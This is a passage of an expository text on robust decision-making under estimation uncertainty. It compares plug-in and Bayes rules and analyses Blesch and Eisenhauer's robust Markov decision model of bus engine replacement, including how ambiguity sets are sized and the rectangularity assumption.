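The plug-in rule's median regret was almost 8 times the Bayes rule's in one regime and 3 times in the other. But the Bayes rule did not dominate in the forward guidance simulations, since it had the higher expected loss at 4.9 per cent of the draws. Both rules had fairly small regret at those draws.

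These figures exclude simulated estimates that led either rule to an extreme path, which made up 1.1 per cent of the estimates in the contemporaneous regime and none in the other. The exclusion mostly helped the plug-in rule, whose loss was higher in 99.8 per cent of the discarded cases. Kitagawa and Martinalli also drew the parameter values from a posterior whose prior is comparable to the Bayes rule's. This favours the Bayes rule, because the test concentrates on economies that its prior makes plausible. A Bayes rule with a badly mistaken prior could do much worse.

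The James–Stein rule, the one the theoretical argument supports, achieved only a small part of the Bayes rule's improvement. With half the standard shrinkage, it beat the plug-in rule at 95.9 per cent of the forward guidance draws, slightly more often than the Bayes rule did, but the median regret ratio was only 1.14. The plug-in rule's main weakness is that it takes large actions where the estimated effect is small and uncertain. Pulling every path toward the current interest rate does little to correct this. The Bayes rule reduces those actions in particular, as ym/(m² + s²) does when there is only one action.

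## As-if and robust plans in a bus replacement problem

In many problems a decision recurs, and each action changes the situation in which the next decision arises. Blesch and Eisenhauer study such a problem in the main application of their paper, reissued as a working paper in 2023. Every month a manager decides whether to replace the engine of a bus, without knowing the distribution of its future mileage. The manager therefore chooses one action at a time, whereas a central bank that announces a path of interest rates chooses several at once.

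### The monthly decision

The problem comes from the economist John Rust, who in 1987 modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the maintenance manager of a bus fleet. Rust wanted to describe what Zurcher did, while Blesch and Eisenhauer ask what a manager in Zurcher's position should do.

The model divides the mileage since the last engine replacement into 78 bins of 5,000 miles. In bin x, a month of basic maintenance costs 0.4x, which is 6 at 75,000 miles. A new engine costs 50 and resets the mileage to zero. The manager also sees other signs of wear, which add a random amount to the value of each action. A plan therefore gives a probability of maintaining the bus at each mileage, and the choice in a given month depends on the wear. The monthly discount factor is 0.9999, so a cost about 6,900 months away counts half as much as a cost today.

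Both costs are higher than Rust's estimates. At his estimates, random wear determines most decisions, and uncertainty about mileage has little effect on them. The higher costs make the problem a better test of the method, but the size of the results does not apply to Zurcher's fleet.

The mileage data come from Rust and consist of 4,292 monthly observations on 37 buses. A bus moved up one mileage bin in about 60 per cent of months, moved up two in 1.2 per cent, and stayed in the same bin in the rest. The manager has to plan without knowing the true probabilities of these three outcomes.

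### Two Bellman equations

In a Markov decision problem, next month's situation depends only on this month's situation and action. Let v(x) be the total discounted payoff that the manager can expect from mileage x onward. The as-if plan treats the estimated probabilities, p̂, as true and solves the Bellman equation

v(x) = max over actions of [payoff now + δ × average of v(next x) under p̂],

where δ is the discount factor. The equation reduces an endless sequence of decisions to one comparison at each mileage, because v already includes the value of acting well later.

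The robust plan replaces the estimate with an ambiguity set, the set of distributions that the manager treats as possible:

v(x) = max over actions of [payoff now + δ × lowest average of v(next x) under any p in the set].

The manager now picks the action with the best worst case, and v is calculated as if every later month will also bring the worst distribution in the set.

Both equations can be solved by putting any guess for v into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most δ, so all starting guesses lead to the same solution. Blesch and Eisenhauer prove this for the robust equation with the random wear included.

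### How ω sets the size of the set

The ambiguity set contains the distributions that a statistical test does not reject at confidence level ω. The distance of a candidate distribution q from the estimate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p̂), and the set admits every q with a divergence of at most

ρ = [ω-quantile of the chi-squared distribution]/(2N),

where N is the number of observations. The chi-squared distribution has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of possible outcomes. Here there are three outcomes, so the formula simplifies to

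ρ = −ln(1 − ω)/N.

With ω = 0, the set contains only the estimate, so the robust plan is the same as the as-if plan. With ω = 1, the set contains every distribution over the increases that appear in the data. In large samples, a set with ω = 0.95 contains the true distribution about 95 per cent of the time.

A bus is worth less the more miles it has, so the worst distribution is one with heavier use. If the value falls steadily with mileage, its average use is roughly √[−2 ln(1 − ω)] standard errors above the estimate.

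| Confidence level ω | Size ρ, 55 observations | Rise in average use, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0019 | 0.46 |
| 0.36 | 0.0081 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.0126 | 1.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.0545 | 2.45 |

The choice of N matters as much as that of ω. Blesch and Eisenhauer estimate p̂ from all 4,292 observations but size the sets with N = 55, the average number of observations per mileage bin. This suits a manager who suspects that use differs at every mileage and can learn about each bin only from its own observations. A manager who thinks that use is the same at every mileage should size the set with N = 4,292, which makes ρ 78 times smaller and the rise in average use nearly nine times smaller.

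The sets also leave out any increase the sample does not contain. If a bus moves up two bins in 1.2 per cent of months, about half of all samples of 55 contain no such month. The robust plan then gives that event zero probability at every ω, just as the plug-in guess is zero after a sample with no black balls.

### Maintenance decisions after seeing the data

For a bus with 75,000 miles, the three plans give these results:

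| Plan | Chance of moving up two bins | Probability of maintaining |
|---|---|---|
| As-if | 1.2% | 25% |
| Robust, ω = 0.50 | 1.7% | 33% |
| Robust, ω = 0.95 | 2.5% | 43% |

Robust plans keep old engines longer than as-if plans do, though one might expect a cautious manager to replace them sooner. In one simulated bus history, the as-if plan replaces the engine after 20 months, at 60,000 miles, and the robust plan with ω = 0.95 replaces it four months later.

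A rough calculation that ignores wear and discounting explains the direction. Suppose mileage rises by μ bins a month and the manager replaces the engine at X bins. Each engine lasts X/μ months, so replacements cost 50μ/X a month. Mileage averages X/2, so maintenance costs 0.2X a month. The total is lowest at X = √(250μ), where it equals √(40μ). With Rust's frequencies, μ is 0.624, so the best replacement point is 12.5 bins, or about 62,000 miles, and the average cost is 5.0 a month.

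At 75,000 miles, keeping the old engine for another month costs 6, but it postpones every later cost by a month, which saves the long-run average cost of 5.0. If the manager expects heavier use, waiting saves more, because a new engine will soon have high mileage too and the long-run average cost is therefore higher. The worst distributions at ω = 0.50 and ω = 0.95 raise it to about 5.3 and 5.6.

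Under the distribution that Blesch and Eisenhauer assume for the random wear, the probability of maintaining is then about 1/[1 + exp(6 − average cost)]. This formula gives 27, 33 and 41 per cent for the three plans, close to the 25, 33 and 43 per cent in the full model.

The results depend heavily on sizing the sets for 55 observations. By the same calculation, if the set were sized for all 4,292, the robust plan at ω = 0.95 would maintain the bus about 28 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the as-if plan.

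### What the 14 per cent measures

Blesch and Eisenhauer also simulate 1,000 buses for 100,000 months, taking the worst distribution at ω = 0.95 as the true one. The as-if plan performs about 14 per cent worse than a manager who trusted the estimates would expect. After about 20,000 months, or nearly 1,700 years, its cost has already reached the total that the manager expected for the whole future.

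This figure compares the as-if plan's result with a forecast, not with the result of a robust plan. In the rough calculation, the as-if plan costs 5.66 a month in the world with heavier use, 13 per cent more than the forecast of 5.00. The best possible plan for that world costs 5.62, so nearly all of the extra cost comes from the heavier use, which no plan could have avoided. A forecast can be badly wrong even when the decision is nearly right, as can also happen when someone chooses the option with the highest estimate and the result disappoints.

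Blesch and Eisenhauer compare the plans directly as the true distribution moves from the estimate toward increasingly bad cases. The robust plan with ω = 0.50 does better than the as-if plan once the truth is worse than the worst case at about ω = 0.2. The plan with ω = 0.95 does better once the truth is worse than the worst case at about ω = 0.5. This fits the urn example, where a player could shrink by up to twice the ideal amount before doing worse than the plug-in rule. Measured in standard errors, the halfway points between the estimate and each plan's worst case are at ω = 0.16 and ω = 0.53.

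These comparisons assume that use is at least as heavy as the estimate. If it is lighter, a robust plan adjusts in the wrong direction. The comparisons also assume that the manager never updates the estimate. A fleet of 37 buses produces 55 new observations in less than two months, so a real manager would discover heavier use long before centuries of losses had built up.

### Acting as if a set were correct

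Manski distinguishes choosing the best worst case within an ambiguity set from applying Wald's maximin criterion. A manager who optimizes against a set estimated from the data acts as if that set were correct, much as a plug-in player acts as if a point estimate were correct. Under Wald's criterion, the manager compares whole decision rules before sampling. The as-if approach is easier because the manager only has to choose one action for the sample observed.

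The difference is easy to see in the urn. Suppose 5 of 50 draws are black. The shares that a standard approximate test does not reject at the 5 per cent level run from 0.043 to 0.214. To minimize the largest squared error over this interval, the player guesses its midpoint, 0.129. For any count r, the midpoint is

(r + 1.92)/(n + 3.84),

which is a shrunken rule with 3.84 imaginary draws. The maximin rule for fifty draws has about seven. A player could get that rule from the interval only by using a confidence level of about 99.2 per cent, and would need a higher level for a larger sample.

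There is therefore no particular reason to expect a set estimate with 95 percent coverage to lead to good decisions. Manski expects that people who use confidence sets for decisions will do better if they stop fixing the coverage in advance. He also notes that researchers who widen a model to make a decision robust often don't state whether the wider set includes everything they consider possible.

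A confidence set does offer a different kind of guarantee. In the urn example, the loss from guessing 0.129 is at most 0.0072 if the interval contains the true share, as such intervals do in about 95 per cent of samples. *Certified Decisions* (2025) studies decisions that come with such a bound and finds that every reasonable one can be written as a worst-case choice over some confidence set. The result does not show which set to use.

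### Choosing ω before seeing the data

Blesch and Eisenhauer choose ω by Wald's method, treating each value of ω as a rule that turns any sample into a plan. They consider the 36 true distributions in which each of the three probabilities is a positive multiple of 0.1. For each distribution, they draw 100 samples of 55 months, solve for plans with ω = 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and simulate how well each plan performs under the true distribution.

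| Criterion | Best ω | As-if plan's rank among the selected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.36 | Last |
| Minimax regret | 0.1 | Second |
| Uniform average | 0 | First |

Even a maximin manager chooses an ω well below 1. If the true distribution is the worst one possible, every month brings the largest increase. Every sample then contains only largest increases, so the as-if plan is the same as the plan for ω = 1. Under other distributions the as-if plan can do better, because it uses the data. Blesch and Eisenhauer point out that the plan for ω = 1 may therefore be inadmissible.

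The robust plan with ω = 0.1 does better than the as-if plan where buses usually move up one bin and rarely two, and the as-if plan does better elsewhere. Rust's buses fit the first description, which is a point in favour of a little robustness. But the grid contains nothing very close to them. Its lowest probability of moving up two bins is 10 per cent, eight times the frequency in Rust's data, and the average probability is one third. The uniform average is therefore mostly over fleets that are driven much more than his.

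Blesch and Eisenhauer also report worst-case performance rescaled to run from zero to one. This shows which ω is best but not how much it saves. The rough cost formula suggests that it saves very little. The worst case for any plan is the distribution with the heaviest use, where even a manager who knew the true distribution would have high costs. With 55 observations, sampling error raises the as-if plan's cost there by less than 0.1 per cent, so no other plan could improve the worst case by more than that. At the rates of use in Rust's data, sampling error raises the plan's cost by about 0.15 per cent.

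With differences this small, 100 samples for each distribution may not be enough to locate the best ω precisely. The maximin value of 0.36 is not one of the eleven levels they solved for, so they must have interpolated it, and they give no margin of error.

### Why the uniform average favours the as-if plan

On a uniform average, the best weight in the urn problem was 0.962, so some shrinking still helped. In the bus problem, a plan with no robustness does best on a uniform average. Blesch and Eisenhauer do not explain this difference. The explanation that follows is an interpretation, based on the direction in which each rule moves the estimate.

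Shrinking estimates toward ½ raises low ones and lowers high ones, which always reduces sampling noise. A robust bus plan raises every estimate of use, because heavier use is always worse for the manager. Raising every estimate by the same amount would add bias without removing any noise. The increase can reduce noise only if it is larger for samples that understate use than for samples that overstate it.

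That happens when buses move up two bins in most months, since an estimate near the maximum has little room to rise. The maximin criterion depends on this kind of distribution, which may be why some robustness improves a plan's score on it. When buses stay in the same bin in most months, the lean is larger for the samples that already overstate use, so it adds noise as well as bias. Each distribution on the grid has a counterpart with the chances of no increase and of a two-bin increase swapped, so the effects on noise largely cancel in the average, while the bias remains.

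A Bayesian with a uniform prior would instead use the equivalent of Laplace's rule, adding three imaginary months to the 55 real ones, one for each possible increase. This pulls estimated average use toward one bin a month. If the sample looks like Rust's data, the estimate rises from 0.624 to 0.643, or by 0.28 standard errors. The smallest positive ω on the list, 0.1, raises it by 0.46 standard errors. If the sample shows average use above one bin a month, the imaginary months lower the estimate, which no value of ω can do.

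On this reading, the result for the uniform average shows that the as-if plan beats plans that lean toward heavy use. It is not evidence against shrinking toward a neutral midpoint, because Blesch and Eisenhauer did not test such a plan. The other two criteria also pick the best plan only from this family, and a plan outside it might do better on them.

### Independence across mileage levels

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst distribution at each mileage separately. This is valid only if the distribution at one mileage places no limits on the distribution at another, an assumption called rectangularity. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) says the assumption is made mainly for tractability and is restrictive in many models built from data. Without it, the worst distributions at two mileages may not be possible together, so the manager can no longer solve the problem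 one mileage at a time.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses an example to show how treating two linked probabilities as independent makes a decision-maker guard against a case that cannot occur. One action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p is unknown but the same for both actions. A decision-maker who chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But if the worst case is calculated with a separate p for each action, both actions can lead to the bad state every time, and the coin toss appears worthless.

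The simulated buses also violate the assumption, as Blesch and Eisenhauer acknowledge, because a single distribution generates mileage in every bin. The violation probably does little harm to the plans they compare before seeing the data. Extra miles are bad at every mileage, so the worst case in each bin is one with more miles, and Blesch and Eisenhauer report only minor differences between these worst cases. The violation does more harm to the results for Rust's data, where the same assumption justifies sizing the sets for 55 observations instead of 4,292.

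Independence also rules out learning, because if heavy use in one month is no evidence about use in the next, the manager has no reason to revise the plan. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but it is less suited to a fleet whose manager receives mileage reports every month.

### Ranking policies only after estimation

The bus problem is small enough to solve again for thousands of imagined samples, but many economic models are not. In *Structural models for policy-making*, Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2022) use a model of young men's schooling and careers that often takes several minutes to solve once. Estimating it requires thousands of solutions, so repeating the estimation for every sample that might have occurred is impractical. They therefore estimate the model once, assume that the true parameters lie in a 90 per cent confidence set, and rank policies using the parameter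 values in that set.

The policy is a $2,000 college tuition subsidy. At the point estimates it raises average schooling by 0.65 years, but the effect ranges from 0.15 to 1.10 years within the set. The model divides people into four types by their initial skills, and a policymaker who can subsidize only one type has to choose which. At the point estimates, Type 2 gains the most, at 0.81 years, and Type 1 the least. A uniform average over the set ranks the types in the same order.

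Type 1 ranks first under maximin because its gain is at least 0.18 years everywhere in the set, compared with 0.17 for Type 2 and zero for the other two. The policymaker gives up the largest expected gain to improve the worst case by 0.01 years, and a slightly different set might reverse the choice. Eisenhauer and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the confidence level and recommend checking nearby levels.

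The policymaker has to set that level by judging how much protection against bad outcomes is worth having, without knowing how often the resulting rule would pick the right group. Blesch and Eisenhauer chose ω by comparing how the resulting rules perform across samples, which the policymaker cannot do.
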